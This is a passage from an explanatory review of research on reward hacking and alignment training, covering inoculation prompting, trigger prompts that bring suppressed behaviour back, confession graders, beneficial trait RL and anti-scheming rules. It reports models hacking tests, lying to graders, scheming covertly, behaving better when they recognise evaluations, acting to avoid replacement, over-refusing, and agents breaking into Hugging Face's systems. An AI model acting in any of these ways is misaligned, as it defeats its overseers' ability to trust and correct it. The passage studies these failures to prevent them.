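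An inoculation prompt can also make a model learn to hack sooner during training. The model then has fewer honest attempts to learn from, so it learns less about coding from a coding exercise.

Recontextualization, a method from Azarbal and colleagues, avoids this problem by using one prompt to generate the model's attempts and another to train on them. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the model first writes its attempts under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, so most of them should be honest. It is then trained as if it had written them under a prompt that allowed misbehaviour, so it learns to work honestly even when it has permission to cheat. If an attempt does contain a hack, training presents the hack as allowed, much as an inoculation prompt would. Tan and colleagues report that the approach can reduce how much models exploit flawed rewards in reinforcement learning.

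### Behaviour that returns with the right prompt

Inoculation teaches a model to link bad behaviour to a request, so the behaviour may return when a prompt resembles that request. Dubiński and colleagues found that it often does, and that the resemblance can be slight. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original model did not.

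They saw a more extreme result with a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to take on the character of Adolf Hitler when a question uses a particular format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in that format. The researchers inoculated ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. With no system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation), seven of the ten then gave the name at most 1% of the time. With the inoculation prompt back in place, the rate was close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought back the Hitler character. A differently worded inoculation prompt left far fewer prompts that triggered the character, so the size of the problem varies a great deal.

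The same weakness affects one of the controls in the original study of emergent misalignment. In that control, users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 models trained on those examples looked fine on the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions came with a similar educational explanation. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and Dubiński and colleagues give several reasons why Anthropic's results were better. One is that Anthropic's models trained on their own answers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, the inoculation prompt brought back misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Reasoning may also help. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 6.3% when the training examples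 came from a reasoning model but had the reasoning removed, and to 3.1% when the reasoning behind each wrong answer was included. Hacking a test is also less clearly evil than the behaviour in their own datasets, so the model may associate it less strongly with misalignment, making that association easier to break. They did not test any of this in full reinforcement learning. Anthropic's evaluations also left out the training prompt, so they don't show what would happen if a user wrote something like it.

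Developers can at least look for triggers more systematically. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produced. The similarity between internal states predicted a trigger's strength better than the similarity between the prompts' text did.

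Other researchers have tried to narrow the range of prompts that trigger bad behaviour. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary inoculation never shows the model how to behave when nobody has asked for the bad behaviour. They set aside a few clean examples, 5% of the data, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts, including some that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt. They repeated these examples to fill a quarter of training, and inoculated the rest. In all six of their settings, this reduced bad behaviour under prompts that hadn't asked for it more than ordinary inoculation did, though some remained. The model could still misbehave on request. Mistakenly including bad examples in the clean set noticeably weakened the protection, whereas inoculating good examples by mistake did little harm.

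Africa and Holmes replace the English request with a new token that users can't type. They first train the token to stand for the bad behaviour while the rest of the model stays fixed, then use it as the inoculation prompt and delete it before release. In tests on bad advice and odd artistic tastes, when a user typed the English request, 12–32% of answers were misaligned after the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues, but at most 8% were after training with the token. The token also worked for models trained on examples of reward hacking. With Qwen, the rate fell from 14.7% to 1.6%. It failed for sycophancy and harassment.

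The token hides the behaviour without deleting it. An automated search with access to the models' weights found prompts that brought back much of the behaviour in two of the three models. Gradient routing is meant to delete it. When a monitor flags an attempt as a hack, training applies the resulting update to a separate set of parameters, which developers remove before release. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tests this in small reinforcement learning tasks with a monitor that misses some hacks. In Africa and Holmes's fine-tuning comparison, gradient routing left less bad behaviour than the token, but two of the three models also kept less of what the trainers wanted them to learn.

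### Keeping updates to trusted directions

The drift penalty limits only how far a model moves from its starting point. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) limit the direction of movement instead. They noticed that when training was going well, the main direction of change in the model's weights stayed much the same between steps 20 and 80. In a run where the model learned to hack, this direction changed much more.

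Their method begins with a small amount of supervised training on clean examples. For each weight matrix, a large table of numbers inside the model, they find the K main directions in which this training changed the matrix's output. During reinforcement learning, they replace each proposed update G with

trusted update = U Λ Uᵀ G

where the columns of U are the trusted directions and Λ weights each one by its importance in the clean training. With a single trusted direction, suppose an update would move the output 3 units along it and 4 units at right angles to it. The method keeps the 3 and discards the 4.

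The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems that contained a loophole. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps because the model was hacking. With five or ten trusted directions, hacking had not taken over by step 200. With one trusted direction, it had not taken over by step 400, when the comparison ended.

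The model's score on problems without the loophole shows how much real ability survived:

| Training method | Best score | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

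All these runs also had a weak drift penalty, which did not prevent the collapse in the first row. Two other methods for smoothing or stabilising training slowed the collapse, but those runs also ended at zero.

Deng and colleagues call their study preliminary, and it covers one small model and one kind of task. The method needs clean examples of the right behaviour, and it could stop a model from learning something useful that those examples don't cover. It also wouldn't block a hack that lay along the trusted directions. They didn't test whether the method prevents wider misalignment, though a model that never learns a hack can't become more widely misaligned from learning it.

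### Rewarding an honest report

OpenAI has trained models to follow their main answer with a "confession" that reports whether they misbehaved. A grader rewards the confession for honesty, separately from the reward for the task.

Rewarding the confession separately from the task removes a reason for the model to lie about a hack, though it gives the model no reason to stop hacking. Suppose a model earns 1 point by hard-coding the answers to some tests. If admitting this lost it the point, it would do better to deny it. With separate rewards, it keeps the point and earns more for the admission. Similarly, according to Hochberg, OpenAI keeps the attempts flagged by its misalignment monitors in training and leaves their rewards unchanged, so that the model doesn't learn to hide from the monitors.

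*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's confession method missed few cases of misbehaviour. It also cites an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models became more willing to admit to hidden goals in quite different tests. This result is encouraging because developers most need confessions about misbehaviour they didn't anticipate.

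But the confession has a grader too, and a model can learn to exploit that grader. Suppose the grader looks for hacks on its own and gives a point whenever the confession agrees with what it found. If it finds 70% of hacks, a model that has cheated earns 0.7 points on average by admitting it and 0.3 by denying it. If it finds only 30%, the figures are reversed and the model earns more by lying. A grader could avoid this by using the confession to guide its search. Confirming a hack is much easier when the model has pointed to the line of code, so an honest admission could earn the point nearly every time. The grader would still have to check each admission, because accepting them unchecked would reward models for confessing to things they hadn't done.

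Training a model to confess also changes the weights it uses for ordinary work, so it could in theory make the model worse at that work. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporting in an add-on that stays switched off while the model writes its main answer.

Honest reporting can reduce hacking itself if the model can report a problem instead of cheating. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company began expanding its graders to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

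Spot checks deter false reports, but in Hochberg's model the amount of checking matters. In the earlier example, a solved task was worth 1 point, honest effort subtracted 0.2 and a hidden cheat earned 0.6 on average. Suppose that reporting a task as impossible earns 0.8, or nothing if a check shows the task was solvable.

| Share of reports checked | What pays best for the agent |
|---|---|
| None | Reporting every task it isn't certain it can solve |
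| One third | Working honestly if the chance that the task is impossible is below 25%, and reporting it otherwise |
| All | Working honestly below 25%, cheating in secret between 25% and 75%, and reporting above 75% |

Checking every report brings back hidden cheating because an agent that is unsure about a task risks earning nothing for an honest mistake.

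## Does rewarding good behaviour in one area improve behaviour in others?

Developers can reward good behaviour directly, and in June 2026 Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the benefits can spread widely. They rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and caution in 5% of its training data, an approach they call beneficial trait RL. The model then did better on most tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful advice. Another model, rewarded for these traits only in conversations about health, also improved on tests unrelated to health. However, the gains were much smaller on prompts from real users, and no outside group appears to have repeated the experiment.

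The idea came partly from OpenAI's use of health data at several stages of training. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, models trained on a lot of this data had done especially well on tests of alignment and safety. The idea also fits the persona account, because if training on bad health advice can shift a model towards a worse character, training on good advice might shift it towards a better one.

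### Fifteen traits in twelve settings

The researchers chose fifteen traits to address long-standing worries that AI might, for example, mislead people, resist correction, exploit loopholes or seek power. They then had a language model write the training conversations. For each conversation, they gave it a description of one trait and one of twelve subject areas, which included medicine, law, education, engineering, creative writing and AI research. They told it to write hard cases, with competing interests, doubtful facts or a user pressing for the wrong thing, so that neither ordinary helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be enough. Each conversation had its own rubric.

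In one example, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel condition. The assistant had earlier cited a 2020 clinical trial with impressive results, but the user can't find it and asks whether it exists. The rubric has four criteria:

- Clearly withdraw the claim that nobody can verify.
- Don't invent citations, links or precise details.
- Summarise the real evidence, keeping Crohn's disease separate from ulcerative colitis, a related condition.
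- Offer only claims that the user can check and defend.

An assistant would fail the third criterion if it only apologised, and the second if it wrote a fluent summary with a new invented reference. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' model answer, the assistant retracts the claim and describes the treatment as promising but unproven for Crohn's.

In another conversation, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visit in 50 minutes, but changing them means updating the robots' software while most are working. The rubric favours the least risky plan that could work. If the plan includes an update, it should cover only a few robots that are charging, with a way to stop and reverse it. Refusing to help and updating every robot would both score badly.

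Some of the fifteen traits are ethical, such as protecting people's safety and dignity. Others are closer to ordinary competence, such as fitting a lot of practical help into a short answer.

### Scores on the traits themselves

These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data, and OpenAI's standard mix made up the rest. The baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on the standard mix. Standard reinforcement learning also changes how a model behaves, so comparing one model before and after training wouldn't show what the conversations contributed.

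On new conversations of the same kind, the baseline scored 0.406 out of 1 and the trait-trained model scored 0.607. The researchers measured seven of the traits separately:

| Trait | What earns a high score | Baseline | Trait-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Making only the strongest claim the evidence supports | 0.371 | 0.542 |
| Metacognitive transparency | Showing assumptions, doubts and corrections | 0.323 | 0.467 |
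| Corrigibility | Accepting correction or shutdown, without manipulation | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| Downside-aware planning | Spotting hazards early and taking reversible steps | 0.372 | 0.576 |
| Power-asymmetry awareness | Protecting the weaker party's freedom and safety | 0.499 | 0.724 |
| Anti-hierarchy governance | Preferring open criteria to prestige or dominance | 0.515 | 0.752 |
| Universalizable fairness | Applying standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places | 0.532 | 0.764 |

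Every score rose, but the scores for openness to correction and transparency about reasoning stayed below 0.5. The released models the researchers tested were also relatively weak in these two areas, although the overall scores of OpenAI's models had been rising from o3 to GPT-5.5 without this particular training.

The table shows that the model learned what it was rewarded for, but it is weaker evidence that the model became better behaved, because the test conversations and rubrics closely resembled the training ones. A model can score much better on a rubric while getting worse by other standards, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with medical answers.

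### Results on outside tests

The more important results come from 53 other evaluations, some public and some internal to OpenAI, with different formats, subjects and graders. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. With so many tests, two or three differences could easily look statistically significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, 30 improvements and three declines were significant. The other 20 tests showed no significant difference.

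The trait-trained model did better on public benchmarks of deception, flattery, reward hacking and harmful actions by agents. It was also less deceptive about its use of tools, although its training hadn't specifically rewarded good behaviour with tools. It did better on nine of ten internal tests of health and mental-health advice, and significantly better on seven. The largest gains on these tests were in factual accuracy, avoiding errors and giving appropriate clinical guidance, which suggests better judgement and not just more caveats.

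Two published examples illustrate the difference. In one, a user wanted to improve a program that detects attacks on people's identity, and said the tests required only a high score on one measure. The baseline suggested making the program return a fixed score without training or testing anything. The trait-trained model suggested examining the data and training a real classifier. In the other, a student had lost the measurements from an enzyme experiment 45 minutes before the report was due. The baseline offered typical values, labelled as illustrative. The trait-trained model told the student not to invent numbers and drafted a short note to explain the loss. Because the researchers picked these examples, they don't show how often the models differed this much.

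### Training on health alone

Some of the outside tests may differ less from the training data than they appear to. One of the fifteen traits, "constraint-honest pragmatism", means pursuing the real goal without quietly breaking the rules that make the task legitimate, which is almost a definition of not reward hacking. One of the twelve subject areas was AI research, including oversight and evaluation. A model could therefore do better on tests of reward hacking because it had practised something very similar.

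To test whether the effect carried over from one subject to another, the researchers trained a model on data that was 5% health conversations and otherwise the same as the baseline's. They tested it on 19 evaluations outside health. It improved on 17, significantly on 14 of those, and got significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points.

| Test outside health (higher is better) | Baseline | Health-only model | Significant? |
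|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding hacks on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | Yes |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | Yes |
| Alignment questions from emergent misalignment research | 0.940 | 0.983 | Yes |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | No |

The last row weakens one of the study's main claims, that training on health alone reduced general misalignment. If the training had no effect on that test, a difference at least this large would still appear about 27% of the time.

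The coding result is the most surprising, since health conversations give a model no practice at dealing with faulty tests. But a score of 0.400, where 1 would mean no hacking, still leaves a great deal of hacking. In a separate test of how well a monitor could detect hacking on impossible coding tasks, the main trait-trained model and the baseline misbehaved at almost the same rate, between 47% and 50%. The size of the improvement therefore seems to depend heavily on the version of the test.

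The training was also broader than its single subject, health, might suggest, because good health advice involves admitting uncertainty, correcting mistakes, weighing risks and sometimes disappointing the person who asked. The experiment shows that a broad set of good habits can carry over from one subject to others, but not that one narrow good habit leads to generally good character. That result would be a closer positive counterpart to emergent misalignment, where the training examples often all contained the same kind of fault.

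### Was it the reward or the conversations?

The baseline never saw the difficult conversations in the trait data, so practice with hard dilemmas might improve a model whatever the grader rewards. To test this, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven.

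This is the study's most informative control, because the two models saw the same prompts and differed only in what their graders rewarded. It also shows that ordinary helpfulness was not enough. But it can't show which of the fifteen traits mattered, or whether a much shorter list would have worked as well. The researchers don't report a similar comparison for health conversations alone.

The control also helps rule out chance differences between training runs as the explanation for the improvement. The study's error bars reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs, and Golechha and colleagues found that runs can differ considerably even when only the random seed changes. The model trained for general helpfulness scored much like the baseline, while all three models trained for good behaviour did better. That pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, although chance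 could still explain some of the individual scores.

The third of those models had no health or science conversations in its trait data, yet it improved on health and mental-health tests about as much as the main model did. Extra practice with medical questions therefore can't explain the main model's better health advice.

### The cost in refusals

A model can look safer simply by refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time across the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chat, refusals nearly doubled but remained low, rising from 1.5% to 2.7%. The researchers acknowledge that the training made the model somewhat more conservative even in ordinary use.

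To see how much of the improvement came from refusals, they looked only at prompts that both models had answered. The trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11. However, seven of those 20 were the trait tests themselves, where the average gain was about 0.20. On the other 13, it was about 0.06, and it varied a great deal:

| Test, using only prompts that both models answered | Baseline | Trait-trained | Change |
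|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 0.145 | 0.364 | +0.218 |
| Users' emotional reliance on the model | 0.874 | 1.000 | +0.126 |
| Deceptive tool use | 0.050 | 0.122 | +0.072 |
| General misalignment | 0.858 | 0.881 | +0.023 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules for its models | 0.792 | 0.808 | +0.016 |
| Scheming (covertly working against instructions) | 0.549 | 0.551 | +0.002 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 0.613 | 0.610 | −0.003 |

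The trait-trained model refused fewer of the coding tasks than the baseline did, so more frequent refusals don't explain the coding result. But on scheming and deceptive reasoning, the improvement disappears once refusals are accounted for, so most of it seems to have come from refusing more.

Refusing may be the right response when a scenario tempts a model to deceive somebody, so leaving out refusals also leaves out cases where the trait-trained model did the right thing and the baseline didn't. Still, refusing to act is weaker evidence of honesty than acting honestly, and it is less useful to someone who needs the task done.

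### Real prompts and the possibility of acting

Alternatively, the training may have taught the model to recognise tests and behave well in them. Outside this study, OpenAI has acknowledged that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of alignment tests. A model could also score well because it is seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the example of a model that keeps its promises only because it infers that a grader is scoring honesty.

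Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used prompts from real users, with privacy protections. These prompts are harder to recognise as tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of the 16, so its improvement wasn't confined to artificial scenarios.

But the average gain on those tests was only 3.6 points. Since the average over all 53 was 9.1, the other 37 must have gained about 11.5 on average, roughly three times as much. Real conversations may offer fewer temptations, which leaves less room to improve. The model may also have behaved better when a scenario looked like a test, and the researchers say their results don't rule this out. Either way, the smaller figure is probably a better guide to what users would notice.

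The researchers also checked whether the training had made misbehaviour harder to detect. A monitor read the models' work, including their reasoning. Its score was the share of bad behaviour it caught multiplied by the share of good behaviour it correctly cleared, so a monitor that got 90% right on each would score 0.81. With the trait-trained model, the score rose from 0.740 to 0.907 on scheming, and slightly on deceptive tool use and coding hacks. This is evidence that the model had not merely learned to hide bad behaviour from this kind of monitor.

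OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later model, released in September, that received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI attributes its progress on alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning, so this result can't show whether rewarding beneficial traits helped. OpenAI also cautions that the absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable, partly because the model may recognise when it is being tested.

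### Did the model just become more capable?

Replacing 5% of the standard data does not seem to have made the model less capable, so it probably didn't appear more honest just because it was a weaker programmer that found fewer hacks. The trait-trained model solved 30.5% of the tasks in a difficult software engineering benchmark, compared with 23.4% for the baseline, and scored 76.2% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5%. It also scored slightly higher in competition mathematics and instruction following, although those differences could be due to chance.

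These results are reassuring because they suggest that the training doesn't make the model less capable, but they also make the gains on alignment tests harder to explain. It isn't obvious why training on conversations about honesty and fairness should make a model better at software engineering. Perhaps habits such as checking assumptions and planning for failure help with both. If so, some of the gains on alignment tests may come from more careful work rather than from the model being less inclined to cheat when it could get away with it.

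### Do the tests measure one underlying trait?

The researchers' explanation is that many kinds of good behaviour depend on a few broad tendencies, so strengthening those tendencies improves performance on seemingly unrelated tests. They looked for signs of this in 13 existing OpenAI models, using 33 alignment evaluations. If a single tendency explained most of the results, models that ranked high on one test would usually rank high on the others.

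Models that ranked high on one test were only slightly more likely to rank high on another. The average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.107, where 1 means that two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. If two tests had that correlation, either ranking would account for only about 1% of the variation in the other. Even two benchmarks of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not correlate strongly.

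The average was still higher than chance would produce. When the researchers shuffled the scores 10,000 times, 95% of the resulting averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029. Part of the relationship came from general ability, and adjusting for this reduced the average to 0.063. The single factor that best accounted for differences between the models explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15–21% in shuffled data. This suggests that the tests have something in common, but it doesn't explain most of the differences between models.

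The weak correlations count against a single general trait that makes a model good or bad. They also weaken the objection that the outside tests merely repeat the training material in a different form, because tests that all measured the same thing should rank the models much more similarly. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that tests of coding hacks, deceptive reasoning and truthfulness may all reflect a tendency towards honesty. They consider this a limitation but also part of their hypothesis, since a shared tendency would explain how scores on such different tests could improve together.

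Correlations between finished models can't show whether rewarding good behaviour in one area improves behaviour in others. Wheat and potato yields might vary independently from farm to farm because different soils suit different crops, yet both could rise in a wet year. Similarly, a change in training could improve many kinds of behaviour even if existing models differ in each for unrelated reasons. The training experiments are therefore better evidence for a shared cause than the correlations are, though they don't show what that cause is. The 13 models also came from one company and shared much of their development, so other developers' models might show a different pattern.

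### Evidence from outside OpenAI

OpenAI wrote the trait descriptions, trained the models, built many of the tests and ran the comparison. Outsiders can't reproduce it exactly without the company's models, standard training data and internal evaluations, but they have tested related ideas on open models.

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, came closest to an independent test. The researchers, from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, gave an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, a document describing how it should behave. The model used the document to write 14,274 prompts about ethical dilemmas and a rubric for each. The two prompts in each pair differed in one important fact, such as whether an agent had permission to act, so the right response to one was wrong for the other.

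The model also graded its own answers during training. The reward was

reward = share of rubric criteria met × share of the document's sections followed

An answer that met three of four criteria and followed six of the document's eight sections would earn 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. Because the reward is the product of the two shares, a model can't make up for ignoring the document by satisfying the rubric.

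All the training prompts called for a single written answer. The main tests instead placed the model in longer tasks where it could use tools and take actions. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on the model's own best answers:

| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical acts by an email agent facing replacement | 79.1% | 9.0% | 3.8% |
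| Harmful tool use on request (0–100) | 22.6 | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| Pursuing goals such as avoiding shutdown | 56.6% | 28.9% | 19.7% |
| Giving the correct answer after a user objects | 84.2% | 85.9% | 86.3% |

The model did about as well as before on harmless tasks with tools, so it hadn't just stopped cooperating. Self-assessment is usually the easiest reward to exploit, but the model applied criteria it had written and checked before training, and its behaviour improved on outside benchmarks. The comparison is with the model before this training, not a compute-matched baseline. However, a rival form of reinforcement learning on the same model reduced the email agent's misconduct only to 25.1%, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

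This supports the claim that good behaviour can carry over to very different situations, but the choice of reward matters. Zhang and colleagues used two rewards, and neither produced broad improvement without the other. When they rewarded the model only for satisfying the rubrics, harmful tool use fell to 16.1, but the training was ineffective against the email agent's misconduct. When they rewarded it only for following the document, harmful tool use rose to 26.7, worse than before training.

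The results also cast doubt on whether reinforcement learning is essential. Supervised fine-tuning matched it on two tests and beat it on the other two. For fine-tuning, the model wrote up to 16 answers to each prompt and the same scoring methods selected the best, so it learned from its own good behaviour rather than someone else's. The benefit may therefore come more from the examples and how researchers choose them than from reinforcement learning.

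The improvement also depended partly on the model reasoning before it acted. After reinforcement learning, the email agent's misconduct rate was 9.0% with reasoning and 32.5% without it. The original model's rate without reasoning was 84.0%, so some of the improvement did not depend on reasoning. Like OpenAI's researchers, Zhang and colleagues leave open how much evaluation awareness affected the results.

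### Good values with unwanted effects

Training a model on a mixture of traits can hide the effect of each one. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained open models on each of 49 values separately, then measured how each affected 66 values in scenarios that forced a choice between two of them. They used either imitation or a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, rather than reinforcement learning.

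They expressed each effect as a share of the largest possible change in that direction. Suppose a model supports fairness in 60% of the relevant scenarios. If training it on honesty raises that to 80%, the score is 0.5, because support rose by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points. If support instead falls to 30%, the score is −0.5, because it fell by 30 of a possible 60 points.

The researchers then tried to predict these effects before training. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity between the model's internal activity when it acted on each value was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45, but still left a lot unexplained. This is a problem for anyone choosing traits from a list, as OpenAI did, because training on one value may have little effect on another that sounds closely related.

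Training a model on one value can also change its other behaviour in unwelcome ways. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on preference data selected for 15 values. Training on positive values made the models safer, but it also led them to express other values, some of which conflicted with the intended one. Training on any of the 15 values increased human-like language, which made the models more validating and sycophantic.

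Those 15 included deception and violence, which the researchers added to study the effects on safety. Good values therefore can't be the whole reason for the increase in flattery, and the conversations or training method that all the models shared may be partly responsible. The labels were also unreliable for some values. Arora and colleagues asked people to check the examples selected for empathy, and the checkers recognised it in only 38%.

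OpenAI's trait-trained model, by contrast, became less sycophantic. The two studies used different models and training methods, so they are only loosely comparable, but what they rewarded may explain part of the difference. A model can earn reward for empathy by agreeing with someone who is upset. OpenAI's rubrics also rewarded the model for correcting false claims, admitting uncertainty and warning users about risks they wanted to ignore.

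## Does teaching principles and reasons work better than rewarding actions alone?

Teaching a model why some behaviour is right usually works better than only showing it the behaviour, at least in tests that differ from its training. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good traits directly, while other researchers first teach a model the principles behind good conduct, using written rules, worked examples or short stories. Most of this teaching happens before reinforcement learning, so the results can't be attributed to reward alone. There is also little evidence that teaching principles stops a model from learning to hack when hacking earns more reward.

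### Constitutional AI

The idea goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). To train a harmless assistant, Anthropic replaced human labels for harm with 16 short written principles, which it called a constitution. The usual approach required tens of thousands of human comparisons, too many for anyone to read and work out what the assistant would learn from them. That approach had also made Anthropic's earlier assistant evasive, because the people comparing answers had favoured ones that dodged sensitive questions.

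Training begins with the model correcting its own answers:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harm. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. The researchers ask it to criticise its answer according to one of the principles. It replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer. It then repeats the criticism and rewriting with other principles, for four revisions in all.
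4. A pretrained model learns to imitate the revised answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model from step 4 writes two answers to each prompt, and another model judges which one better fits a principle. If the judge gives the first answer a 70% chance of being better, the label is 0.7. A reward model learns from about 183,000 of these judgements and 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness, and its score becomes the reward.

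Human raters found the model trained by imitation alone less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. After reinforcement learning, it was less harmful than both and almost never evasive. Reward therefore made a large difference here. The imitation stage mainly gave the model better answers to start from, so reinforcement learning took less trial and error.

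Written principles didn't prevent over-optimization of the reward. With too much training, the model became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to its answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it firmly rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues got better answers by adding principles against overreacting. When the judge reasoned step by step, it tended to assign its choice a probability close to 1, so they also limited the probabilities used as labels to between 0.4 and 0.6.

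### One principle in place of many

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a detailed list. They trained one reward model using principles that targeted five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation, and another using only the broad principle. On multiple-choice questions about such traits, the second model did almost as well as the first. It did worst on questions about a model insisting on its own identity, where it preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time.

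This worked only with the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters. The next largest, with 52 billion, could not reliably recognise most of the traits. A broad principle leaves a lot for the model to work out, so a model probably needs to understand the world well before the principle is much use.

Kundu and colleagues then trained a model by reinforcement learning, using the broad principle and human judgements of helpfulness. The resulting model was nearly as harmless as one trained with the original constitution, and it expressed less desire for power or survival. When they left out the helpfulness judgements, the model performed best after about 250 steps and then became evasive.

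These tests measured models' stated preferences, not their behaviour when they had a chance to gain power. Kundu and colleagues also found that detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms. They warn that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to a model whose judgement is hard to inspect.

### Teaching the model its rules

In Constitutional AI, the principles shape the training data, but the final model never learns their text. It has to infer them from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rules themselves:

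1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it a set of prompts with the relevant safety rules attached, and have it reason about those rules before it answers. Use a reward model that can see the rules to discard poor results.
3. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and answers. To imitate them, it must learn to recall the rules without seeing them.
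4. Apply reinforcement learning, with a grader that can see the rules.

In OpenAI's example, a user sends the o1 model a coded message asking how to take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recalls that the rules forbid helping people to break the law, recognises the code as a trick and refuses. o1 resisted such tricks better than GPT-4o and other companies' models did, and it refused fewer harmless requests. The models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of o1's advantage came from the new method.

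In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the method works well for deciding which requests to refuse, but thinks it would be dangerous as the main way to align more capable models. Reasoning carefully about rules helps a model that shares its developers' aims avoid mistakes, but a model with different aims could use the same skill to find actions the rules fail to forbid. The method also depends on the rules being right, and a written list can't anticipate every conflict between them.

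### Rules against scheming

OpenAI later used deliberative alignment against a more serious problem than harmful requests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a joint study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short set of rules before acting:

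- Take no covert actions and don't deceive anyone strategically.
- Treat any pressure to break that rule as a violation of OpenAI's core policy.
- Report violations, so that one deception doesn't lead to another.
- When unsure whether something is a violation, assume that it is.
- If it is impossible to comply, refuse to act and say so openly.

Other principles required the models to share their reasoning, follow the rules even in unfamiliar situations, and reject excuses such as serving a greater good. A model punished for getting caught being dishonest might learn to hide its dishonesty better, and OpenAI hoped that giving a model reasons to be honest would avoid this.

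The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The tests covered more than 180 environments that different researchers had built separately from the training environments. This is strong evidence that the training carried over to new tasks, though a few serious failures remained.

However, the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. To check, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing passages about being evaluated made covert actions more common, and adding such passages made them rarer. The anti-scheming training also made the models mention evaluation more often in their reasoning. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from recognising the tests, but these experiments don't show how much.

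The improvement was smaller in conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, where the rate of deception fell by just over half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. The reduction in the scheming tests was about 97%. OpenAI measured the two reductions differently and doesn't fully understand why they differ, but thinks evaluation awareness may be one reason.

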